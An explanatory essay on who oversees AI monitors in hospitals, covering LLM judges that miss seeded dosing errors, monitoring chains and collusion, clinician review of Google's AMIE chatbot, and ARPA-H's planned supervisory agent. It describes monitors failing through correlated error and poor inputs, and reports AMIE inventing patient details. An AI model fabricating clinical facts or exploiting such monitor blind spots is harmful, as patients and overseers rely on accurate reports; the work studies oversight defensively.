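# Who monitors AI monitors in clinical settings: oversight layers, how they fail, and who is accountable

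## What AI monitors do in hospitals and who stands above them

An AI monitor is an AI system that checks the outputs or actions of another AI system, or the work of a clinician. Hospitals, developers and public funders are now building them for scans, prescriptions and orders. A monitor can fail like any other clinical equipment, so someone must decide who checks it, how often, and what authority they have to switch it off.

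For example, an AI agent (here a language model that can read a patient's electronic record and place orders in it) finds that a patient's blood potassium is 3.1 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). The hospital's instructions call for 10 mEq of potassium by mouth for every 0.1 mEq/L below 3.5, so the right dose is 40 mEq, but the agent orders 400 mEq. An AI monitor reads the order and passes it, and a clinician with forty other orders waiting signs it.

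The patient is fictional, but the dosing instruction comes from *MedAgentBench* (2025), a simulated record system for testing medical agents. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same system to test whether monitors catch this kind of error. Ghafouri took correct sequences of agent actions, put one known error into a copy of each, and showed both versions separately to six LLM judges, which are large language models (LLMs) that grade or flag another model's output. Nine of the copies contained a potassium or magnesium dose ten times too high. When shown the agent's full work, five of the judges flagged all nine. The sixth, MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four. So a monitor has missed this kind of error, as in the potassium story, though this was one model working on a simulated record with no real patient.

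### AI that checks AI, and AI that checks clinicians

The potassium monitor checks another machine. So do the five independent models in Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), which read the same head scan as a brain-bleed detector and warn the radiologist when their answers diverge from its answer. ARPA-H, the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, is paying a Stanford team to build a supervisory agent, an AI monitor that watches AI agents at work in patient care. The agents under it will look after people with heart failure between visits, and ARPA-H plans for them to write and modify prescriptions. (Not every automatic check involves a learned model. *ClinGuard* (2026) puts a separate layer of fixed rules over clinical agents, and its developers so far claim no safety benefit for it.)

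Other monitors check people. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) review several in *From model failure to system harm*, including software that prompts a doctor during a colonoscopy and a language model that advises clinicians on their cases in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics.

One tool can also have both roles. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. The clinician and the tool are meant to check each other, and neither is a neutral judge when they disagree. Accepting the flag may mean a needless biopsy, while overriding it means extra documentation and the risk that the record will show the clinician was wrong.

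### The layers above an order

An oversight layer is one in a series of checks, made by a person, a machine or an institution, that can stop or correct an error. The potassium order has seven layers, counting the agent's own chance to hold back. The speeds in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Layer | What it has in view | How fast it can act | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored system (the ordering agent) | The task and the records it retrieves | Seconds | Its own order, by abstaining or handing over to a person |
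| AI monitor | Whatever part of the agent's work the hospital feeds it | Seconds | One order, if the hospital lets it block; otherwise it only flags |
| Clinician | The patient, the chart and the proposed order | Minutes | One order |
| Hospital committee | Totals, incident reports, complaints | Days to months | The tool's use for a patient group, a ward or the whole hospital |
| Vendor | The model's internals, and results from many hospitals so far as they report them | Weeks to months | A software version, for every customer |
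| Regulator or accreditor | Applications, adverse-event reports, inspections | Weeks to years | A product's place on the market, or a hospital's accreditation |
| Courts and insurers | One dispute, or a history of claims, after harm | Years | No order directly; they impose damages, higher premiums or refusals of cover |

Only the agent, the monitor and the clinician can act before the patient swallows the 400 mEq dose; everyone else can only protect later patients. Those who can act in time mostly have less authority over the agent. The clinician can refuse this order but usually cannot switch off the agent that wrote it, and the committee that can switch it off won't hear about the order until next month.

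Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, apply this division to a tool that detects bleeding on head scans. The radiologist overrides a single wrong report, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. They describe monitoring as a signal-detection task in which an overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. In their account, monitoring is ineffective unless the overseer also has the authority, the skill and a workable way to intervene. They use the term "illusion of human control" for cases where people have the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm.

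That warning fits the clinician in the potassium case rather well. Hospitals rely heavily on having a clinician in the loop, meaning that a clinician reviews an AI output before it affects a patient. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a summary from Duke Health's AI governance programme, lists four conditions for this to work: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. A clinician with forty orders waiting has the authority but may not have the time.

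The information an oversight layer receives matters as much as its power to stop actions. Ghafouri tested this by varying what judges could see. Judges given only the task and the agent's final answer could not tell correct sequences of actions from faulty ones, and they flagged 56% of the correct ones. Adding the list of the agent's actions helped them distinguish the two, but they still flagged around 40% of the correct sequences. That figure fell to 7% when they could also read what the record system had returned, such as the potassium result. A monitor that a hospital connects only to the agent's final message is therefore of little use.

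The same is true of the slower layers, which often get poor information. Most monitoring of radiology AI is still done by people reviewing a small hand-labelled sample after the fact, according to Stanford HAI, and hospitals usually cannot inspect the models because vendors sell them as closed products. The products also change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had gone through software updates, so a monitor validated against an old version may now be checking a different system.

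Oversight above the hospital varies by country. In the EU, *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, reads the Act as requiring them to name qualified staff for each high-risk system, with the authority and technical means to deactivate it. This requirement will bind hospitals once the Act's high-risk duties apply. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* reports that 12 of the 50 states that responded had a government agency responsible for monitoring AI use in health care, and another 13 were developing one. In the US, the main hospital accreditor, the Joint Commission, has issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and clinician group. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, still find it unclear who in the US is responsible for setting the rules, validating the models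 and paying when things go wrong.

### The regress of checkers

Every layer in the table can fail, so adding layers does not by itself solve the problem. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) took up a question from the Roman poet Juvenal. If the first guards need guarding, so do the second, which leads to what Hurwicz called "an infinite regress of guardians". A hospital has a limited number of checkers, so the chain either stops at a checker whom nobody checks or loops back, with somebody near the bottom checking somebody near the top.

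Hurwicz proposed arranging monitors in a loop. As *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) restates it, B monitors A, C monitors B's monitoring, and A monitors C's. Strulovici objects that each monitor in the loop has some indirect power over its own monitor, which invites collusion.

Straight chains of monitors do no better in Strulovici's model. Suppose each monitor earns a reward for exposing a false accusation by the monitor before it. The culprit would pay to keep the discovery quiet, so the reward must be at least as large as the culprit's penalty. But a large reward tempts the monitor to accuse without investigating. To deter that, the penalty for a false accusation must exceed the reward, with some margin because investigations sometimes miss. That penalty requires a still larger reward at the next link, and so on up the chain. The rewards and penalties grow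 without limit, so on any bounded budget truthful investigation breaks down all along the chain.

The theorem assumes monitors who have no ethical motives and can bribe each other. Language models do not take bribes, so the proof does not apply to the machine links in the chain. It is more relevant to the people and firms around them, such as a company that sells a hospital both the agent and its monitor. The nearest thing to collusion between machines requires no motive. It is correlated error, where two checks tend to miss the same mistakes.

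Economists have suggested ways to keep monitors doing their job. Hurwicz put some hope in "intervenors", people whose own standards rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to discipline the guardians below them. He thought such people were rare but did exist. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, which gives it a reason to monitor even when its observations are private and costly. Hospital staff can also test a monitor with a seeded error, a known mistake inserted on purpose to see whether the monitor catches it.

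### Counting what a monitor catches

Evaluating a check requires the ground truth, the correct answer for each case. Its sensitivity is the share of errors it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags.

A hypothetical hospital's AI systems produce 100,000 outputs a month, of which 500 are harmful. Its AI monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, so it catches 400 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 6,965 of the 99,500 harmless ones.

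| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless outputs | 6,965 | 92,535 | 99,500 |
| Total | 7,365 | 92,635 | 100,000 |

Of the 7,365 alerts, 400 are real, or about 5.4%. That is roughly one in 18. If a member of staff spends five minutes on each alert, the month's alerts take some 614 hours, or nearly four people working full time, most of it spent confirming that nothing was wrong. The monitor does do something for this money. Before it, one output in 200 was harmful; among those it passes, the figure is about one in 926. (This also means that a clinician who reviews only the passed outputs will look at hundreds of good ones before meeting a bad one, which is not a recipe for alertness.)

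The stipulated rates fall within the range that Ghafouri measured. When given the full record of the agent's work, the six judges caught between 71% and 96% of errors and wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of correct sequences. In the stipulated hospital, the judge that caught 96% of errors and flagged 14% of correct sequences would catch 480 harmful outputs a month and raise 13,930 false alarms, so about 3% of its alerts would be real. The judge that caught 71% and flagged 1% would catch 355 and raise 995 false alarms, so about 26% of its alerts would be real. The error rates alone can't determine which judge to use, because the choice also depends on how the hospital weighs 125 more missed harms a month against nearly 13,000 fewer wasted reviews.

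The share of a monitor's warnings that are real also depends on how common errors are. For the strongest of the six judges, Ghafouri calculates that 25% of warnings would be real if 1% of the agent's actions were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. When the agent improves, therefore, its monitor's warnings become less believable, even though the monitor has not changed. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, write more generally that a diagnostic system's worth depends on prevalence and on the reference standard behind its scores.

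In the example, 500 outputs are harmful by stipulation, and Ghafouri knew which sequences were faulty from having inserted the faults. A working hospital has no such reference standard and knows only about the harmful outputs it discovers. After reviewing the alerts, it can count the 400 it caught, but the 100 it missed are mixed in with 92,535 harmless outputs that look the same. The hospital cannot calculate its monitor's sensitivity until someone reviews all of those outputs or a patient comes to harm. A second check would find some of the 100, but how many depends on whether it tends to miss the same kinds of output as the monitor.

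People who work on clinical AI propose four kinds of overseer for the monitor. Some want the treating clinician to be the final check. *Expert Consensus Best Practices for the Safe, Ethical, and Effective Design*, for example, keeps health professionals as the primary decision-makers over medical chatbots. Others would have a second AI system supervise the monitor because they worry, as Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said in Becker's Health IT (2026), that humans are "terrible at vigilance" and that there are not enough of them. Some want the hospital to be responsible for monitoring. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, would put a chief health AI officer in charge of vetting models, monitoring them and phasing out weak ones. Others look to regulators and independent evaluators, as in the heart-failure programme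 for which ARPA-H has contracted the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the results independently.

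## The view that the treating clinician should be the final check

The best argument for the clinician is about information. The agent that ordered the potassium and the monitor that passed it both read the same electronic record. If a nurse has put the wrong patient's name on the blood sample, both programs will reason correctly from a false number and agree with each other. The clinician can go to the bedside, ask about cramps or vomiting, and send a second sample. Price, in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), describes this person as the provider in the room, who "presumably knows the patient" and the health system, and so can judge whether the AI is safe to use here. (A lot hangs on "presumably".)

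Medicine also has a precedent for this kind of oversight. Senior doctors supervise trainees, and in some settings they co-sign the prescriptions and referrals of physician assistants and nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training). A hospital that puts an AI system in the junior clinician's place need not create a new profession or change who holds the licence. But Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, note that this kind of supervision has no standard protocol and varies widely between jurisdictions.

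Making the treating clinician the final check also helps with accountability, because patients can identify that person. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to identify who answers for an AI-assisted decision, ask that person to reconsider, and get reasons and a remedy. Patients seem to want a clinician in this role. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients thought it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI. Physicians want it too, although they have a stake in the answer. In a poll reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said physicians should keep final authority over AI recommendations. These surveys are evidence about trust, but they don't show how many errors clinicians catch, which requires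 looking at working designs.

### A physician who reviews afterwards

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research chatbot for diagnostic conversations. Vedadi and colleagues built a "guardrailed" version that interviews the patient but leaves all individual advice to a physician. This version works in four steps.

1. A dialogue agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, questions the patient by text. It collects the history, forms a provisional list of diagnoses, asks questions that help to tell them apart, and finally gives the patient a summary to correct.
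2. Before each reply goes out, a second agent screens it for individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation fitted to this patient. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts.
3. A third agent writes up the patient's account, the measurable findings, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician opens the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side and edits them. The physician then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis before this point.

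So even here, the physician isn't the only check. The agent in step 2 is an AI monitor, and nobody reads its decisions before the patient sees the reply.

To test the design, patient actors played each of 60 scripted cases three times: once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice and wrote the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and a separate panel of physicians scored the results.

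| Measure | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct first-listed diagnosis (scored by an AI rater) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages that the overseer accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable ratings for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
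| Cases in which the overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

AMIE did best on most measures, but the last row is more relevant to who should be the final check. The overseers' edits improved the diagnosis in four of 60 AMIE cases and made it worse in 13. Their edits improved the human clinicians' diagnoses more often. Part of this may be regression to the mean, as Vedadi and colleagues point out, since a good draft has more room to get worse than to improve. Still, the overseers did poorly as a safeguard. The panel judged that they had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE cases.

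In the overseers' defense, they consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up or recalled incorrectly, improved its follow-up plans, and often added advice to seek more urgent care. The scoring may have captured these edits badly. Nobody had trained the overseers for the task, and in interviews they complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient directly. I think that complaint matters most, because it means the design removed the clinician's main advantage, direct contact with the patient, and left the overseers to judge a text.

 

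Omissions can also be hard to spot from the text alone. In one note, AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. An overseer could catch that only by going back to the transcript. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* raises the same worry about software that writes up consultations, because clinicians are accountable for notes they did not fully write and must spot omissions that aren't evident in the finished text.

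The work was also tiring. Overseers thought that about 40% of note sections needed clinically significant edits, and AMIE's notes took longer to review than the human ones because they were longer. Review still took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, though comparing across studies makes this figure rough. If it holds, a physician who only reviewed could handle about 1.7 patients in the time of one text consultation, which is a small gain compared with the number of conversations a chatbot can hold at once.

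### A physician who watches live

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments chatted with it up to five days before their visit. This version told patients about possible diagnoses, framed as topics to discuss with their clinician, so a physician's approval afterwards would have come too late to affect what they were told.

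Instead, one of seven internal medicine physicians watched each chat through a shared screen on a video call. The supervisor had to interrupt in any of four circumstances:

- immediate concern about harm to the patient or others
- significant emotional distress related to the chat
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

Afterwards the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. A different clinician received the transcript before seeing the patient at the appointment.

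The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, but they made remarks to patients three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

Zero stops in 100 chats is evidence against a stop rate above about 3%, by the usual 95% standard, but a rate of 1% or 2% remains quite possible. If every chat has the same chance *p* of needing a stop, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats is (1 − *p*)^100, which is 37% when *p* is 1% and just under 5% when *p* is 3%. At a 1% rate, a clinic that ran 10,000 such chats a year would have about 100 that a supervisor ought to stop. Getting the upper limit down to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a stop. Brodeur and colleagues also changed the underlying model after 50 encounters, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini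 2.5 Flash, so the upper limit for either model alone is nearer 6%.

Those limits hold only for patients like the ones in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the protocol excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Two people whose chats revealed such concerns are not among the 100. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less inclined to argue with the chatbot or tell it things they had read online.

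The absence of stops is also ambiguous, because a stop requires both a dangerous conversation and a supervisor who recognises it. It could mean that the chatbot was safe or that the supervisor was inattentive. Deliberately seeded errors could have distinguished between these explanations, but the protocol describes none. Other results are somewhat reassuring. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and blinded physicians found no significant difference in safety between its management plans, which patients never saw, and the clinicians' own.

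The same ratings give the clinician's defenders some of their best evidence. The clinicians' plans scored significantly higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness. They had examined the patient and could read the medical record, while AMIE had only the chat. (They also had AMIE's transcript, so this wasn't an even contest.)

Live supervision requires a physician's full attention for every conversation. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this demand and offer the method as a gold standard for safety oversight. The telehealth company Alan Health tried a somewhat less demanding version with its chatbot Mo that required a general practitioner to rate every reply within 15 minutes. Vedadi and colleagues object that the supply of clinicians limits how far any such scheme can grow.

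### Four conditions for a real check

In the commentary that Duke Health summarises, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) argue that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to oversight. Their four conditions show how differently the two AMIE designs treat the physician.

| Condition | Guardrailed AMIE | Beth Israel supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | General instructions, no training in the review task | Safety training on the four stopping criteria |
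| Time to assess its outputs | About 60% of the time of a text consultation | The whole of every chat |
| Authority to challenge it | No advice reaches the patient without approval | Power to end the chat |
| Practical ability to intervene | Editing or a follow-up consultation | Immediate interruption, then a conversation with the patient |

The Beth Israel supervisors performed well, but they were not the treating clinicians. In 16 of the 60 surveys the treating clinicians returned, they reported having had no chance to read the AMIE material before the appointment. Staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so better software might fix part of this. Even so, the time condition failed strikingly often for a well-resourced study at an academic hospital.

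*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable, which the four conditions only imply. A doctor who can no longer do the procedure without the tool has little practical freedom to reject its output.

Individual clinicians cannot control any of these conditions, so Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to build them in at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it. *Beyond Automation* agrees and warns that without them, a process with a human formally in the loop can remain "substantively machine-led". Naming an overseer, as the EU AI Act requires, does not give that person time to do the job.

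### The case against relying on the clinician

Toro-Tobon and colleagues think this approach rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians can look after patients while reliably finding and correcting the errors of complex systems whose workings they cannot see. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend clinician review. The critics think this moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

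In the thyroid nodule example, an endocrinologist who overrides the tool has more to explain than one who accepts its flag, and may face liability if the tool was right. A clinician can therefore have good reason to defer even when their own judgement is better, and extra time or training would not remove that reason.

Thyroid scanning also complicates the claim that the clinician brings independent information. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, while the accuracy of the operators' biopsy recommendations was 69.8% before they saw its output and 69.2% after. Five patients are far too few to support a general conclusion, but the operator's choice of view and pressure determines the image the tool receives, so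 one bad scan can lead to errors by both the operator and the tool.

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, give three reasons why clinician review fails. AI can amplify existing inequities at very large scale; working constraints prevent clinicians from questioning outputs properly; and a single reviewer cannot see harms specific to people who belong to several groups at once.

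The last of these is the hardest to address by training clinicians better. In a hypothetical example, a tool misses a disease in 10% of patients who have it, but in 20% of those who are older women from one ethnic minority. A doctor who sees ten such women with the disease in a year should expect two misses instead of one. But even if the tool had the same 10% miss rate for everyone, about 26% of doctors would see two or more misses by chance. Even an attentive doctor couldn't detect the disparity from so few patients, so someone has to pool cases from many doctors.

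Abulibdeh and colleagues add that in many low- and middle-income countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads, an oversight model that assumes a human is always available is unrealistic and may increase risk. Price makes a related point about underfunded settings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He expects medical schools to close the gap in clinicians' knowledge of AI over time, but he is less hopeful about workload and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

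A more radical objection is that the clinician's check makes care worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that AI systems alone can outperform humans with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. Overseers in the AMIE trial also made 13 diagnoses worse. The objection is serious when the written record contains the whole case, but weaker at the bedside, where some relevant facts are not recorded until a clinician questions or examines the patient. The Beth Israel ratings for practicality suggest that those facts matter.

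### Redesigning the role

Those who want the clinician to be the final check can accept much of this and reply that the clinician's job should change. The critics would also keep clinicians involved. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose, among other measures, treating AI as one input to clinical deliberation, giving community bodies the power to suspend harmful systems, and increasing the liability of the institutions that build and deploy them.

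*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, then the AI result, then the final decision, and counting how often clinicians change a right decision to a wrong one as well as how often they correct a wrong one. A hospital could then learn whether its clinicians' checks help, which it now mostly has to assume. The review also recommends that the tool abstain on inputs it cannot support and that clinicians have a way to consult an expert.

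Another option is to focus clinicians' attention where the risk is. Baydili and colleagues would audit administrative tasks after the fact and reserve stronger controls, applied beforehand, for diagnoses, treatments and orders that a system can execute itself. Vedadi and colleagues describe a similar approach in India, where ASHABot answers community health workers' questions over WhatsApp and passes those it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This partly answers the objection about countries with few clinicians, since nobody has to watch every exchange.

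Defenders can also make the view more modest and much more defensible by giving up the idea that the clinician guarantees everything. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers validate updates and document limitations, hospitals evaluate and monitor the tool locally, and clinicians interpret its output for each patient. Under this division, the hospital would look for the pattern among older women in the example above, and the clinician would remain the final check on decisions about individual patients.

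If clinicians review only the risky or doubtful outputs, something else has to select them, and clinicians never see the ones it wrongly passes over. ASHABot can refer a question to the nurse-midwives only if it detects that it cannot answer, so a confident wrong answer goes straight to the health worker. Reviewing every output avoids this problem, but at the pace of the AMIE overseers, each physician could cover at most about 1.7 times as many patients as they could see by text without the AI.

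## The view that a second AI system should do the supervising

The first argument for a second AI is the volume of output to check. Suppose a health system gives an AI agent to 5,000 patients with heart failure, and the agent produces four messages or proposed actions a day for each patient. Reviewing those 20,000 outputs at one minute each would take 333 clinician hours a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. No hospital will pay for that, and if one did, the agent would save no labour.

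The outputs also arrive at all hours. A patient whose ankles swell on Saturday night will send a message that night, and ARPA-H points out that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. A machine can check the agent's reply within seconds, and it doesn't tire. Fixed rules apply the same criteria to every output, although a language model's verdict can change with the wording of a case. Supporters of this view need to show only that a machine check is better than no check, even if it is worse than an attentive doctor, because most of the 20,000 outputs would otherwise go unchecked.

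### ADVOCATE

ARPA-H is trying out supervision by a second AI system in ADVOCATE (Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation), a four-year programme worth up to $62.7 million. By September 2026, ARPA-H had announced six teams.

| Team | Role | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Patient-facing agent | A clinical decision engine with a voice interface that chooses the most useful diagnostic questions |
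| Tempus AI | Patient-facing agent | An extension of its Olivia patient app, with deeper analysis when a patient's health changes |
| Updoc | Patient-facing agent | A conversational model whose proposed actions must pass rules built by clinicians |
| Stanford University | Supervisory agent | A three-stage pipeline that monitors the patient-facing agents |
| Duke University | Testing in health systems | Validation across five health systems and rural sites |
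| Kaiser Permanente | Testing in health systems | Deployment across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics, with randomised trials |

The patient-facing agents will do some of what a cardiologist could do over the phone. The supervisor is meant to be "disease-agnostic", so that hospitals can later use it to supervise agents for other conditions. Programme manager Haider Warraich expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the patient-facing agents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

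ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the document that invited bids, states that the supervisor is meant to "get past the current paradigm", in which a clinician has to approve what a model proposes before it affects a patient. The quotation comes from the January version, which ARPA-H amended in February (SamSearch, 2026). John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fierce Healthcare that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

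Both sides would involve clinicians in risky cases. The supervising AI would send risky outputs to a clinician, and participating health systems must require clinician approval in high-risk situations. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a machine can be trusted to pick out the cases a clinician needs to see.

### One prescription, three stages

ARPA-H describes Stanford's supervisor in a single sentence, as a "compute-escalating" pipeline, meaning each stage uses more computing power than the one before. The stages are an outlier filter, a rule-based screen and a deep-research auditing agent. The following case is invented, and its details are guesses at how such a pipeline might work.

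A 74-year-old woman with heart failure takes 25 mg a day of spironolactone, a drug that makes the body retain potassium. On Saturday night she reports swollen ankles, and her agent proposes raising the dose to 50 mg. Her last potassium reading, ten weeks ago, was 4.8 mEq/L.

1. The outlier filter compares the proposal with thousands of earlier ones. The dose is ordinary, but most patients who get this increase have had a potassium test in the past month, so the filter sends the case on.
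2. The rule-based screen applies two written limits: no more than 50 mg a day, and no increase if the last potassium was above 5.0. The proposal satisfies both.
3. The auditing agent splits the reasoning behind the proposal into separate claims and looks for evidence for each. One claim is that her potassium is low enough for a higher dose. A scanned letter from an urgent-care clinic shows that four days ago she started trimethoprim, an antibiotic that can raise potassium. The auditing agent marks the claim as unsupported and sends the proposal to the clinician on call.

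ARPA-H says the pipeline will produce "inspectable per-claim rationales". These would help here because the clinician would have one claim and one letter to check, instead of the whole record.

But suppose the filter had treated a ten-week gap between tests as normal. If cases that look normal leave the pipeline at the first stage, nothing would have read the letter. The announcement doesn't specify whether such cases leave then. Sending every case to the auditing agent would prevent this, but it would also lose the savings that justify the stages.

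Speed is another difficulty. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond in under a second by the end of the second development phase, but an agent that searches a patient's record for old letters may well take longer. The prescription would then have to wait for the audit or go ahead without it. Waiting is fine when prescribing spironolactone, but less so when advising someone with chest pain.

### Who checks the supervisor, and who can overrule it

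The main outside evaluator is the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. ARPA-H plans two independent studies, starting nine and 21 months into the programme and lasting two months each. The first uses synthetic data and simulated patients. The second involves real users and compares the patient-facing agents with cardiologists. The laboratory must also test the agents on edge cases. Both studies come before the large randomised trials, and no third study is scheduled in the solicitation. However, ARPA-H also expects the laboratory to assess clinical outcomes.

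Clinicians will review the supervisor's judgements by hand during development. In their trials, the health systems will test how well it works as a monitor, and Stanford must seek FDA qualification for it as a tool for evaluating medical devices. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* barred any organisation bidding to run the health-system trials from also bidding to build either kind of agent.

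ARPA-H's targets for the supervisor are less demanding than they look. By the second study, ARPA-H wants the supervisor to score above 95% on "ability to ascertain accuracy of clinical agent", while the patient-facing agents must keep their serious error rate below 3%. At a 3% error rate, a supervisor that approved everything would be right about serious errors 97% of the time, which is above the 95% target. ARPA-H presumably wants more than that, but a useful target would set separate figures for sensitivity and false alarms.

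ARPA-H can drop teams that do badly in the studies, but Stanford is the only team building a supervisor. Dropping it would leave three patient-facing agents without a supervisor, so ARPA-H may find it awkward to act on a bad result from Stanford.

Under the solicitation, the supervisor decides whether an output can proceed or must go to a clinician, and it can trigger a hard stop that switches the patient-facing agent to a "safe mode". The developers must also build a protocol that lets the supervisor take direct, live control of the agent. Health systems, however, set the limits on what an agent may do alone. The later award announcement describes a supervisor that detects unsafe recommendations, without mentioning a power to block them.

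The technical plan does not state who may overrule a stop or who is accountable for a wrong one. Suppose the supervisor withholds a needed diuretic on Saturday night, the patient is in hospital by Sunday, and no clinician picks up the case until Monday. ARPA-H asks the supervisor to weigh the risk of inaction as well as action, but the plan does not specify what an agent in safe mode still does for a patient. The argument about nights and weekends is also somewhat weaker here, because handing a case to a clinician works only if one is available to take it.

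### A monitor that counts votes

Stanford's monitor for brain-bleed detection is much further along and has published results. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) call it the Ensembled Monitoring Model in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. It works without access to the internal workings of the commercial tool it checks. Five neural networks, trained for the same task as the tool, each answer yes or no to whether a scan shows a bleed. The number that match the tool's answer indicates how much confidence to place in it.

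| Networks that agree with the tool | If the tool reports a bleed | If the tool reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| Three or four | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| One or two | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
| None | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

When confidence in the tool's answer is decreased, the radiologist can set it aside and read the scan conventionally. Stanford HAI also suggests getting a second opinion. The cut-offs are uneven because most "no bleed" answers are right, and a more sensitive setting would cause too many false alarms. This means four of the five networks can detect a bleed that the tool missed, and the radiologist will still get no warning.

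Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on a commercial, FDA-cleared tool, using 2,919 head scans. The tool was right and all five networks agreed with it in 1,479 scans, or 51%. In another 138, the tool was wrong and all five networks agreed with it. The tool made 592 errors in total, so the monitor gave its highest confidence rating to 23% of them. Fang and colleagues call these 138 scans a small percentage of cases, and they are about 5% of all scans.

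Of those 138 errors, 117 were missed bleeds, the more dangerous kind. The paper lists these cases as negative for a bleed, and its counts match the 1,315 real bleeds in the dataset only if "negative" means the tool's answer. All five networks agreed with that answer, so the radiologist would have received a signal to trust it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases could create false confidence.

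They also estimated what the warnings would be worth, as the relative gain in accuracy set against the rate of false alarms.

| Share of scans with a bleed | Tool reports a bleed: gain / false alarms | Tool reports no bleed: gain / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

When bleeds are rare, many of the tool's positive reports are wrong, so warnings about them catch many errors. Warnings about its negative reports mostly waste time in that case, because those reports are almost always right. About 6.5% of emergency head scans at Stanford's own hospital showed a bleed, which puts the emergency department near the bottom row.

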